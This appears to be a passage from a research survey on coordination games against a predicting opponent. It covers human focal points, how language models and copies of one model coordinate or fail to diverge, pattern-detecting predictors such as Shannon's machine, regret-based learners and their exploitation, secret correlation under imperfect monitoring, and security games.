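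Alaoui and colleagues gave people a test of strategic sophistication, labelled them by their scores, and had them play the battle of the sexes within and across the high- and low-scoring groups. A match paid 50 to one player and either 51 or 70 to the other. High scorers gave way more often to low scorers than to other high scorers. Mixed pairs therefore matched more often, usually on the low scorer's preferred option. Being thought clever was a disadvantage in this game but an advantage in a variant with different payoffs for a mismatch.

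Neither study includes an opponent who predicts the players' choices. Members of a team with one shared payoff do not have Ann and Ben's conflict, but an experimenter can create it by accident, for instance by paying one member a cent more for a particular option. The remedy that worked for Alaoui and colleagues was a known difference between the partners, but an opponent who sees the same labels can also work out who will give way.

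### What language models find obvious

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the 14 Amsterdam and 14 Nottingham questions, with the same three instructions. The table shows the agreement index for people and for two families of large open-weight models, with answers pooled within each family.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam:** people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
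| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham:** people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

When they try to match, the models do about as well as people, and sometimes better. The larger difference is in the first column, where neither group has a reason to match. There, people agree barely more often than chance, while the models agree about twice as often as chance. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions, so part of the models' success depends on being paired with closely related models.

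On the questions where models coordinated less well than people, the two groups often favoured different answers. Asked to coordinate on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever came first in the list, but when told to choose the option most unlike the rest, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Given the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000 because it is a round number, and many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When the options were winning money, champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, people strongly favoured money, with an agreement index of 4.33 out of a possible 5. The models leaned towards chocolate, with an index of 2.71.

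These differences reduce coordination in groups that mix people and models. When Aharon and colleagues combined the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B, the coordination index fell below its value for people alone by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Telling the model that it and its partner came from the relevant city narrowed the gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. More reasoning did not improve the model's matching. With high reasoning effort and the Nottingham prompt, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league.

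None of these tasks included a predictor, but the results suggest that a language model would often be wrong at first if it guessed a human team's choice from what seems obvious to the model itself. A prompt about the team's background would probably correct many of these errors.

The study's competitive task is a bargaining game in which each of two players assigns every disk on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disk, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Aharon and colleagues set GPT-oss-120B against the recorded choices of university students. The model earned 29.1 and the students 31.7, compared with 23.8 and 27.6 when students played each other. A fixed rule that claimed every disk, without predicting the students' choices, earned 37.5 and left the students with −11.1. It profited because the students had often and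 predictably conceded disks, and they could not react because their choices were already recorded.

Aharon and colleagues also asked models to guess from a terrain map where a missing hiker was found, in 65 real cases. Prompting the models to think about landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all cases. In the 36 cases where another model judged that the hiker had ended up at a conspicuous spot, the average error fell by 170 metres from 2,580. That model had seen the true location when it sorted the cases, so a searcher could not know beforehand when the prompt would help. Unlike an opponent, the hiker also has no reason to avoid obvious places.

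### Copies that cannot spread out

If copies of one model have trouble choosing differently when they are rewarded for it, they will also have trouble getting away from an opponent who runs another copy. On the open questions of Ballestero and colleagues, copies agreed far more often than people did, even when rewarded for differing:

| | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
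|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models respond to the reward. When they had to match on a number, 79% of their answers were "1", up from 6% when any number would do. For letters, half of their answers were "e", the most common letter in English, while people mostly wrote "a". A predictor should therefore first find out whether it faces people or models.

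Individual models differed widely from the averages. Two copies of Google's Gemma3-27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when rewarded for differing, slightly more often than when rewarded for matching. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. Most models wrote that they should name something obscure, which was the right idea, but two copies that search for an obscure city in the same way can easily stop at the same step of the regress and name the same city.

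Ballestero and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models that they faced an exact copy made no significant difference on average, although it helped models that do not reason at length before answering. Giving each copy a different human persona still left the models well behind people. Asking the models to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random worked better, and copies agreed only 12% of the time. The models could therefore have spread out more than they did. A team could use the same instruction to become harder to predict, but its members would match each other less often.

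These models were available in November 2025, and some later ones do better. Sinishaw and colleagues told 13 models that they were playing a copy of themselves. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best outcome. In games where the players had to make different choices, three small Gemma models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two players with exactly the same information cannot make different choices that reliably, so the copies of Luna probably based their choices on which was Player 1 and which was Player 2.

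Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied what happens when copies of a language model can correct their mistakes. Two copies had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. In one version, an agent got its ball only if the other chose a different one. The copies chose the same ball, saw that they had collided, and both switched to the same second ball. With randomness in the models' output turned off, they never finished, even when one had the title "Leader" and the other "Follower". Under these rules, two agents who each picked a remaining ball uniformly at random would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. In the other version, where both had to choose the same ball, random picking would take 36 steps on average.

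Instructing each copy to predict its partner helped less than one might expect. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the copies had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to separate. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out one division of the task from the visible scene and then take the part that its title implied. Across all their versions of the game, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for partner prediction. However, an opponent who could see the scene and the titles could work out the same division, and the tests did not include such an opponent.

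Agents in larger groups can also all make the same change at once. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to reach a target with their combined guesses, knowing only whether their last attempt was too high or too low. Most groups running the small model Llama 3.1 8B never reached the target. The agents raised their guesses together, overshot, and then lowered them together. Some noted in their reasoning that the group was oscillating but still did not take up different roles.

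Copies of the same model also sometimes fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical instance in a signalling game where several conventions would have worked equally well, and the models still did not settle on a convention. In a second game, the models could match either by the meaning of the options or by the structure of the payoffs, and they switched between the two. Copies can therefore fail to match even when an opponent who knows both conventions has only two possibilities to consider.

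## How partners and predictors use the record of past choices

Two players who fail to match still learn something, because their choices set two options apart from the rest. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) studies this effect in isolation. The two players face m options without names or order, see each other's choices after every round, and stop as soon as they match. Both follow the same rule, which can't refer to the name of an option or to which of them is player 1.

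### Breaking the tie with history

If two players try to choose the same one of three options but pick different ones, only the third is untouched, so both pick it in the second round. They match in the first round with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second, for an average of 1⅔ rounds. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call the general rule *loop avoidance*: players never make a choice that could leave them in a position equivalent to their current one. With five options, players who miss in the first round choose among the three untouched options, and if they miss again, both pick the last one left.

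This rule guarantees a match within (m + 1)/2 rounds if the number of options, m, is odd. If m is even, the untouched options run out two at a time, so there is never a single one left for both partners to choose, and a match is not guaranteed. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no rule can guarantee a match when m is even.

The smallest even case is familiar from the pavement, where two people trying to pass each other keep stepping to the same side. The best rule there is *wait-or-move*. After a miss, each player tosses a coin to decide between her own first choice and her partner's, and they repeat this until they match. Each toss succeeds half the time, so a miss costs two more rounds on average. Since the players miss in the first round with probability 1 − 1/m, the expected time is

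1 + 2(1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m.

| Options | Shortest expected time, in rounds | Rule that achieves it | Shortest guaranteed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | wait-or-move | none |
| 3 | 1.67 | loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | wait-or-move, among others | none |
| 5 | 2.33 | loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | wait-or-move | none |
| 7 | 2.71 | wait-or-move | 4, by loop avoidance |
| 26 | 2.92 | wait-or-move | none |

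Players who ignored the record and chose at random would need 26 rounds on average to match on one of 26 options. With the record, they need fewer than three. However, their random choices must be independent. Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two computers running the same pseudorandom generator could swap choices in the same rounds forever and never match.

Learning agents often use the record more crudely. In *fictitious play*, each agent counts how often its partner has chosen each option and takes the best response to those frequencies. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, analyzes a closely related rule for two agents who must both go left or both go right. Each agent makes its first choice by tossing a coin. If the choices match, each agent expects the other to repeat its choice, and both keep going the same way.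 If they differ, each agent expects the other to repeat its choice and switches sides, so they miss again. The counts are then level, and the agents toss again. A failed toss therefore takes up two rounds instead of one, and the expected time to coordinate is 3 rounds, compared with 2 for wait-or-move.

Once the agents have matched, every further round strengthens the habit. Boutilier wants this because agents that have found a convention should be able to stop deliberating about it.

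### Three predictors with the same record

In the matching game with a predictor, the opponent also sees these rounds. If there are three options and no penalty, and the members miss in the first round, loop avoidance sends both to the third option, and a predictor who knows the rule names it. Wait-or-move is much safer. The first miss singles out two options, like "a" and "b" in the alphabet game, and the members secure 1/4 by tossing coins between them. But they must keep tossing after they match, even though habit and the rule's usual purpose both favor stopping.

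A predictor who doesn't know the team's rule has to infer it from the record. Three simple predictors each look up something different in the record. Each needs to track only one member, because whenever the members match, they have all chosen the same option as her.

- The *last-action predictor* names the option she chose in the previous round.
- The *frequency predictor* counts her choices so far and names the most common one.
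- The *context predictor* keeps a separate count for each recent context. In its simplest form it looks at her last choice and names the option that has most often followed it.

The last kind is also called a Markov predictor, and its order is the number of most recent choices it uses.

The table shows ten rounds of the two-option game, worked out from the rules. H and T stand for heads and tails. A question mark means the predictor has no evidence or a tie, so it guesses by tossing a coin. The members of the third team toss separate coins, and in the draw shown they match in five rounds.

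| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team repeats** | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Last action | ? | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Frequency | ? | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Context | ? | ? | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| **Team alternates** | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Last action | ? | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |
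| Frequency | ? | H | ? | H | ? | H | ? | H | ? | H |
| Context | ? | ? | ? | T | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| **Team mixes:** tracked member | H | H | T | H | T | T | T | H | H | T |
| Other member | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | T | H | H |
| Last action | ? | H | H | T | H | T | T | T | H | H |
| Frequency | ? | H | H | H | H | H | ? | T | ? | H |
| Context | ? | ? | H | ? | ? | H | ? | T | T | ? |

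Without a penalty, the team scores 1 for each match that the predictor misses. Counting a coin-toss guess as half a miss gives these totals:

| | Last action | Frequency | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team repeats** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Team alternates** | 9.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Team mixes**, this draw | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Team mixes**, average draw | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Alternation does better against the first two predictors than a shared secret draw, which averages 5 in ten rounds. The frequency predictor does worse than a coin toss. After each heads, heads is one ahead in the count, so the predictor chooses heads and the team plays tails. After each tails, the counts are level and it has to guess. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, use this sequence to show that such a predictor can err 75% of the time.

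The context predictor needs three rounds to learn what follows heads and what follows tails, and after that it predicts every match correctly. Against the mixing team, extra memory doesn't help any predictor, and the differences in that row are due to chance. However, mixing also causes the team's members to miss each other in five rounds.

### Longer patterns and a predictor that must randomise

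A team can defeat the one-step context predictor by repeating a slightly longer pattern, such as H, H, T, T. Heads now follows heads half the time, and the predictor's count lags behind just as the frequency count did, so the team again scores three times in four. A predictor that uses the last two choices learns that two heads always lead to tails, and it predicts the team's choices correctly once each pair has occurred.

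Feder and his co-authors prove that this escalation favours the predictor in the long run. Over a long enough sequence, a context predictor that gradually lengthens its context does as well as the best predictor with any fixed, finite memory. A finite memory is enough to predict any repeating pattern, so no such pattern protects a team indefinitely. It can still protect a team for a while, because a predictor that uses the last k choices between two options needs evidence on 2ᵏ contexts before it can predict reliably, or 32 contexts when k = 5.

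The predictor also has to keep its next guess secret. If its rule is deterministic and the members know it, they can calculate the guess from the public record and both choose the other option. They then match every round and the predictor is always wrong, even though the members have no secret of their own. Feder and colleagues conclude that a predictor has to randomise to do well on every sequence. Theirs randomises when the counts of the two options are nearly equal and becomes less random as the gap between them grows. This lowers its error rate on the alternating sequence to about a half.

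### Why successful choices leave a pattern

Few teams would set out to play H, H, T, T, but ordinary learning can produce it. A *reinforcement learner* becomes more likely to repeat a choice that paid and less likely to repeat one that didn't. In the extreme version, each member repeats her choice after a score and switches after a loss. Suppose both members do this against the last-action predictor and begin by scoring on heads:

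1. They repeat heads, and the predictor names it.
2. They switch to tails, while the predictor still names heads, so they score.
3. They repeat tails, and the predictor names it.
4. They switch back to heads and score.

The members play H, H, T, T and score in every second round. They stay together because they share one payoff and react to it in the same way. That common reaction acts as a convention, and anyone who records the payoffs along with the choices can see it. It works only if the members start on the same side, because otherwise both switch after every round and never score. Learners that gradually shift their probabilities make the pattern less clear, but they keep the tendency that causes it.

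In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines that detect patterns in an opponent's choices. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules of both machines and simulates them. Claude Shannon's machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the opponent won the round before last, whether he then repeated or changed his choice, and whether he won the last round. For each situation, the machine records whether the opponent repeated or changed his choice the last two times it occurred. If he did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that he will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random.

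A team that switches after every loss is easy for such a machine to exploit, because the switching rule is itself a predictable convention. The machine needs to encounter each of the eight situations at most twice, so it guesses at random in no more than about sixteen rounds. After that, it catches every match. The team then loses every round and therefore switches every round, which looks like simple alternation to anyone who sees only the choices.

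David Hagelbarger's earlier machine uses the same kind of situations, seen from its own side, and keeps a counter for each that stops at +3 and −3. The limit reduces the influence of old evidence, which helps against an opponent who changes habits. The machine is certain to follow its counter only if doing so worked the last two times. If it worked once, the odds of following it are three to one. At Bell Laboratories, Shannon's simpler machine beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got almost the same result in ten simulated games of 100 rounds, with an average of 55.8 to 44.2.

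Breazu and colleagues then wrote a predictor that searches the whole record for the longest recent sequence that has occurred before. After 50 rounds it was behind Shannon's machine in three games out of ten. After 100 rounds it led in all ten, and after 200 it led by an average score of 113.7 to 86.3. A predictor with a longer memory thus starts more slowly, as the theory would suggest. The programs usually beat human players too, but the results varied so much from person to person that the team did not report them.

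### Regret

A learner that randomises and adjusts slowly avoids the crudest of these patterns. Researchers usually judge such learners by their *regret*. After any number of rounds, it is

the total that the best single option would have earned − the total the learner earned,

with everyone else's choices held as they were. A learner is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do.

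The team that alternated against the context predictor scored 1.5. If it had always matched on heads against the same ten guesses, it would have scored 5.5, so its regret, treating the team as a single learner, is 4. A no-regret learner could not keep accumulating regret at that rate.

Regret ignores how an opponent would have reacted to different choices. The last-action predictor guessed heads nearly every time against the repeating team. Always choosing tails would have scored 9.5 against those same guesses, so the team has a regret of 9. But a team that had actually chosen tails every time would have scored 0.5, because the predictor would have switched to guessing tails. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for opponents who react, and shows that no method can keep it low when the players have unlimited memory.

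Ordinary regret still gives a guarantee when interests are strictly opposed. Always matching on the option the predictor named least often would have earned an average of at least 1 − (1 + c)/m, the value of a shared secret draw. A no-regret team whose members share their secret draws does as well in the long run.

An opponent who knows the learning rule can still make small gains. Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Learning against No-Regret Learners*, notes that a no-regret learner's probabilities change little from one round to the next, so an opponent can use the current probabilities to forecast the next ones, though not the specific action the learner will draw. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, identify two sources of gain against a common family of rules. The first is the time the learner takes to abandon bad options, which yields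 a gain that grows like 1/η, where η is the size of the learner's adjustments. The second is the learner's delayed reaction to changing play, which yields a gain that grows like ηT over T rounds. With 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, both gains are on the order of 100, or about 0.01 per round. In games of pure conflict, the learner's regret limits the total gain, so the average gain per round approaches zero as the game goes on.

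### When knowing the rule pays

That protection can fail in games where the players' interests are only partly opposed. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give an example in which the learner has three options. Below, the first number is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's. The 0.01 stands for a small number that depends on the learning rule.

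| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, which is 0 here. It is the most the opponent could earn by announcing a strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible.

Now suppose the learner is *mean-based*, meaning it rarely picks an option whose past total is well behind another's. Many standard no-regret rules have this property. In a simplified run of 1,000 rounds, the opponent plays top for the first 500. Left has then accumulated 5 points, right 0 and middle −500, so the learner has been choosing left. The opponent switches to bottom. Left loses its lead within about five rounds, and the learner moves to right. Middle is now the best reply, but it starts 500 points behind right and catches up only at the end of the run. Meanwhile, the opponent collects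 2 points in each of about 495 rounds, an average of almost 1 point per round over the whole run.

The learner's regret is roughly zero throughout this defeat. It earned about 0 in total, and it would have earned about the same by always choosing right or always choosing middle. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, distinguish low regret, which describes past performance, from being mean-based, which describes what the learner will do next. They regard mean-based learners as predictable but not necessarily exploitable. Their account of earlier work on auctions shows how a predictable learner can be exploited. A seller attracts a learning bidder with low prices and then raises them, and the bidder keeps bidding high because its totals still mostly reflect the early bargains.

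A stronger guarantee, having no *swap regret*, closes this gap. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one option with another in every round where it used the first. In the example, replacing right with middle would have gained about 495 points. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent facing a learner with no swap regret can't do better than the Stackelberg value, apart from gains that vanish on average. The same is true if the learner has only two options or if the game is one of pure conflict.

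Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be much harder than in the example. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) raised the question of whether an efficient method exists for mean-based learners. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come within a fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game, even when the opponent knows the learner's rule exactly. This result concerns the hardest games, and a simple plan may still do well in others. Exploitation is also harder when the opponent doesn't know the learner's payoffs. According to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), an opponent who knows only that the learner has one of two payoff tables can't reliably get the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner.

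### Two learners without regret

Because the matching game with a predictor is one of pure conflict between the team and the predictor, no-regret learning protects the team if it learns as one player with shared secret random draws. This guarantee no longer holds when the members learn separately.

Suppose there are two options and no penalty, both members always choose heads, and the predictor always names heads. The team scores nothing, but each member has zero regret and zero swap regret, because if she alone had chosen tails, she would have failed to match her partner and still scored nothing. The deadlock is fragile, since a member who sometimes chooses tails gives her partner a reason to do the same, but regret guarantees do not require either member to try tails.

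D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing against no-regret players*, constructs related cases with two learners who are rewarded for matching each other's choices and an outsider whose payoff depends on what they do. In one case, the learners match on their first option and stay there forever. In another, which differs in how they break ties, they match on one option, match on the other, fail to match, and then repeat these three rounds forever. The outsider has only one action, so it can't take advantage of them, and in the second case it loses 1/3 per round. A predictor who could choose its guesses could predict every match in the cycle after seeing it once or twice, even though both learners satisfy the no-regret condition.

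## What a team can secure when its history is observed

A team that agrees on a plan before the game can avoid such deadlocks. It can also use the record as a source of shared random numbers, because after each round both members know the result of the other's private coin flip. If the predictor did not see some of their past choices, the members can turn those choices into a shared secret. What the team can secure therefore depends on how much of its history the predictor sees.

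### Bits of uncertainty

*Entropy* is the average unpredictability of a random choice, measured in bits. For a choice X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a letter picked uniformly from the alphabet has log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads as often as Schelling's respondents named it, 36 times in 42, has about 0.59 bits, and the choice of a member who always says heads has zero.

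*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin flip, and an observer sees the result half the time and nothing otherwise. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits when the observer sees the result and 1 bit otherwise, so H(X|Y) is half a bit.

Two coins can leave an observer with the same entropy but different chances of guessing correctly. The observer who sees the fair coin half the time is left with half a bit on average, and will name the right side 75% of the time. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time also has an entropy of half a bit, but someone who never sees it can be right 89% of the time by always guessing heads.

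### When the predictor sees everything

With *perfect monitoring*, the predictor sees every past choice exactly, so the random numbers in the record are not secret. When a round begins, only private information is still hidden, such as the result of the coin each member is about to toss. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) makes this point about a three-player version of matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as the two-option matching game with a predictor and no penalty. Given any history, the two members' next choices are independent of each other, so an opponent who has seen the whole history faces only private mixing. The limit of 1/4 for private mixing therefore applies in every round.

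The members could do better if they started with a shared secret, but only until they used it up. With 100 secret bits, they could match perfectly for the first 100 rounds of the two-option game, averaging 1/2. They would average 1/4 again in the remaining rounds, so their average over 10,000 rounds would be 0.2525.

This limit also assumes that the predictor has unlimited computing power. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) describes the earlier research on entropy in repeated games as a theory of players without computational limits. If the members feed their 100 bits into a cryptographic generator, they get a much longer sequence, but its entropy is still at most 100 bits, and an opponent could in principle try every possible seed. A predictor that can't break the generator couldn't tell the sequence from fair coin tosses, so a team with a short secret key could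 go on averaging 1/2 against it.

### Replacing the secrets that play gives away

Under *imperfect monitoring*, the predictor sees the team's choices only through a noisy signal. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, worked out the most that a team can guarantee in such games. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, restate the result using four random quantities that describe a typical round:

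- R is the phase of the plan. It has two possible values, and the predictor knows which one applies.
- Q is the shared secret that the members consult before choosing.
- A is the combination of choices they make. Once they have consulted Q, any further randomness is private.
- S is the signal that the predictor receives about A.

The team can keep up a plan in the long run if

H(Q, A | S, R) ≥ H(Q | R).

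The right side is the amount of secret information the plan uses per round. The left side is the amount of information the members share after the round that the predictor still lacks, including the old secret and the choices they have just seen each other make. So each round must leave the team with at least as much secret information as it used. The team's secured payoff is the best average payoff it can get from a plan that meets this condition, against a predictor who knows the phase and all the probabilities and always makes the best guess.

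An equivalent way to write the condition is

H(A | Q, S, R) ≥ H(Q | R) − H(Q | S, R).

The left side is the fresh randomness in the members' choices that the predictor missed, and the right side is what the predictor's signal revealed about the secret. Under perfect monitoring, the left side is zero, so the signal must reveal nothing about the secret. Since the predictor sees the choices themselves, they can't depend on the secret, and the members can only use private mixing.

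At the other extreme, the team's secret lasts indefinitely if the opponent never learns anything about the team's choices. The members can toss a coin once at the start and play the result in every round. "Always heads" is then a safe convention, because the opponent can't find out whether the team chose heads or tails.

Valizadeh and Gohari also prove that no plan can do better than this condition allows. A predictor who knows the team's plan can calculate the odds of each choice from the signals received so far and make the best guess in every round. The secrets the team has gained, minus those it has given away, then equal the predictor's remaining uncertainty about all the team's past choices. This uncertainty is an entropy, which can't be negative, so the team can never give away more secrets than it has already gained.

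### Playing in blocks

The members can't use a choice as a secret until they have both seen it, and by then the round is over. They therefore divide the game into long blocks and use each block to prepare for the next:

1. In the opening block, the members toss separate coins and record each other's choices.
2. Each member applies the same agreed formula to that record. The result is a shorter string of bits about which the predictor knows almost nothing.
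3. In the next block, both follow these bits and add private randomness where the plan requires it.
4. They apply a formula to the old bits and the new choices to get the bits for the block after that, and so on.

Valizadeh and Gohari show that the team secures just as much when its members don't know which rounds the predictor missed. Gossner and Tomala had assumed that the members know this, because the members in their model also see the predictor's signals.

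The members can get an almost perfect secret bit without knowing which rounds the predictor missed. Suppose the predictor misses each round with probability one half, and the members note whether the first member chose heads an odd or an even number of times in ten rounds. If the predictor missed at least one of those choices, it can do no better than guess between odd and even. It sees all ten with probability 1/1,024. The proof uses a more efficient method, *random hashing*, which extracts nearly all the hidden randomness.

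The predictor may know the formulas, the block boundaries and the team's probabilities. It lacks only the choices it missed. The members can ignore the predictor's guesses because their own choices supply everything they need.

The opening block may have to be longer than the rest. If separate coin tosses leave 0.4 secret bits per round and the later blocks need one bit per round, the opening block must be more than 2.5 times as long as each later one. When a plan uses exactly as many secret bits as it creates, Valizadeh and Gohari add a short stretch of private mixing to each block to build up a small reserve.

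### What a few missed rounds are worth

The condition applies to the two-option game without a penalty. Suppose the predictor sees both members' choices in most rounds but misses a share f completely, and doesn't learn about the missed rounds later from its own score.

The team can alternate between two kinds of round. In a gathering round, the members toss separate coins, which pays 1/4 on average and produces two random bits. The predictor misses 2f of these on average. In a spending round, they follow a shared secret bit, which pays 1/2. If the predictor misses that round, the bit is still secret and the team can use it again, so the average cost is only 1 − f bits. The two balance when the share of gathering rounds is (1 − f)/(1 + f), and the average payoff is then

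(1 + 3f) / (4(1 + f)).

| Rounds the predictor misses | Gathering rounds | Team's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.49 |

A predictor that misses one round in five therefore allows the team to score a third more often than one that sees everything.

The team can sometimes do better by gathering and using secret randomness in the same round. Suppose the predictor misses half the rounds. In each round, the members consult a secret bit that names a side, and each member privately follows it with probability 0.92 and otherwise chooses the other side. They match 85% of the time, and the predictor names the right side in half of those rounds, so the team averages 0.426, compared with 0.417 if it gathers and uses randomness in separate rounds. The members' private deviations supply just enough new randomness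 to replace what the predictor learns.

This does not always improve the result. If the predictor misses only one round in five, the members can follow the secret bit at most about 77% of the time without running out of secrets. They would then average 0.32, against 0.33 from separate rounds. Gossner, Laraki and Tomala study this trade-off in general in *Informationally optimal correlation* (2009). They fully characterise the best solutions when two members have two options each, and use them to compute the values of some repeated games with signals.

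### When one observed choice reveals another

An opponent can also see part of what a side is doing in the current round and infer the rest. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in *security games*, in which a defender randomly assigns a few guards to many targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. The usual models assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not where the guards are that day.

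In one example, two rangers protect four areas of a wildlife reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The defender chooses at random among three schedules that together give every area the intended level of protection. A poacher who watches a single area in the morning can always find an unguarded one in the afternoon. If a ranger is in the watched area, the defender must be using the third schedule, which leaves two known areas empty in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, the defender is using one of the other two, which both leave the bottom-left area empty in the afternoon.

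Xu and colleagues call this the *curse of correlation* and prove that a defender can't escape it entirely. If the defender has only two guards, seeing one at a target makes it less likely that other targets have a guard. On average, observing any target whose protection is uncertain reduces the total entropy of the others.

The defender can still limit the damage. For example, a defender with two guards and four targets may want each target guarded half the time. It could toss a coin to decide between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding targets 3 and 4, but an attacker who can see target 1 would then know which targets are unguarded. The defender could instead choose uniformly among all six pairs of targets, which raises the entropy of the plan from 1 bit to about 2.6. Each target is still guarded half the time, but seeing target 1 no longer helps the attacker choose among targets 2, 3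 and 4. If the attacker has to attack one of those three, it will find that target unguarded half the time, as it would have without looking.

Xu and colleagues generally recommend that the defender first work out how often to protect each target as if nobody were watching, then use the most random plan that provides that protection. A plan designed for one particular leak could in theory do better, but defenders rarely know what an attacker can see. An attacker could also spread false information about which targets it is watching to draw guards away from the one it wants. In the researchers' experiments, the most random plan performed nearly as well as the ideal plan for a known leak, and it held up better when the defender had misjudged the leak. Finding the most random plan is computationally hard in general, but efficient methods exist for some important cases.

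This remedy works because the defender, unlike a team that has to match, doesn't want the guards' positions to depend on each other. If the predictor sees one team member's choice before guessing, it can name the only option on which the team could match. The team then scores nothing in that round, even if its members share a secret. Hiding part of the record from the predictor therefore helps little unless the current choices are also hidden until it has guessed.

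### When random bits are scarce

So far, each member could toss as many private coins as she liked. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* also covers a single player who must base every choice on a given random source, such as one toss of a particular coin per round. Let J(h) be the highest payoff she can secure in one round with a randomised choice whose entropy is at most h.

In the version of matching pennies where she gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, J(1) is 1/2. With half a bit, she can choose one side 89% of the time and the other 11%. Her opponent avoids the likelier side, so J(1/2) is only 0.11.

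Over many rounds, she can do better by saving her randomness for some of them. If she plays heads in every odd round and tosses a fair coin in every even one, she still uses only half a bit per round on average. She loses every odd round but wins half of the even ones, for an average of 1/4, even if the opponent knows which rounds are which.

In general, the player can switch between two ways of playing in any proportion, so her long-run secured payoff is given by the *concave envelope* of J, the lowest curve that never falls below J and never bends upwards. Gossner and Vieille proved this in 2002. In matching pennies, the envelope is the straight line h/2, so half a bit per round secures 1/4.

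A coin that lands heads 89% of the time supplies this half bit. A player who follows each toss secures 0.11, while one who saves the tosses and converts them into fair random bits secures more than twice as much.

Valizadeh and Gohari extend the result to random sources that leak. If the opponent sees a signal Y about each random draw X, the player has H(X|Y) usable bits per round. If she tosses fair coins and half of the tosses leak, she can again secure 1/4. She doesn't need to know which tosses have leaked, and knowing wouldn't let her secure more in the long run.

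According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, knowing that a player has little randomness doesn't always help an opponent in games that aren't pure conflict.

A team whose members share a random source and have no private coins acts like a single player with limited randomness, so J also shows how much each shared bit is worth. In the alphabet game without a penalty, the team can spread its matches evenly over k letters at a cost of log₂ k bits per round, which secures 1 − 1/k:

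| Shared secret bits per round | Letters used | Secured payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 4.7 | 26 | 0.96 |

The first bit is worth as much as all the rest together, with a little to spare.

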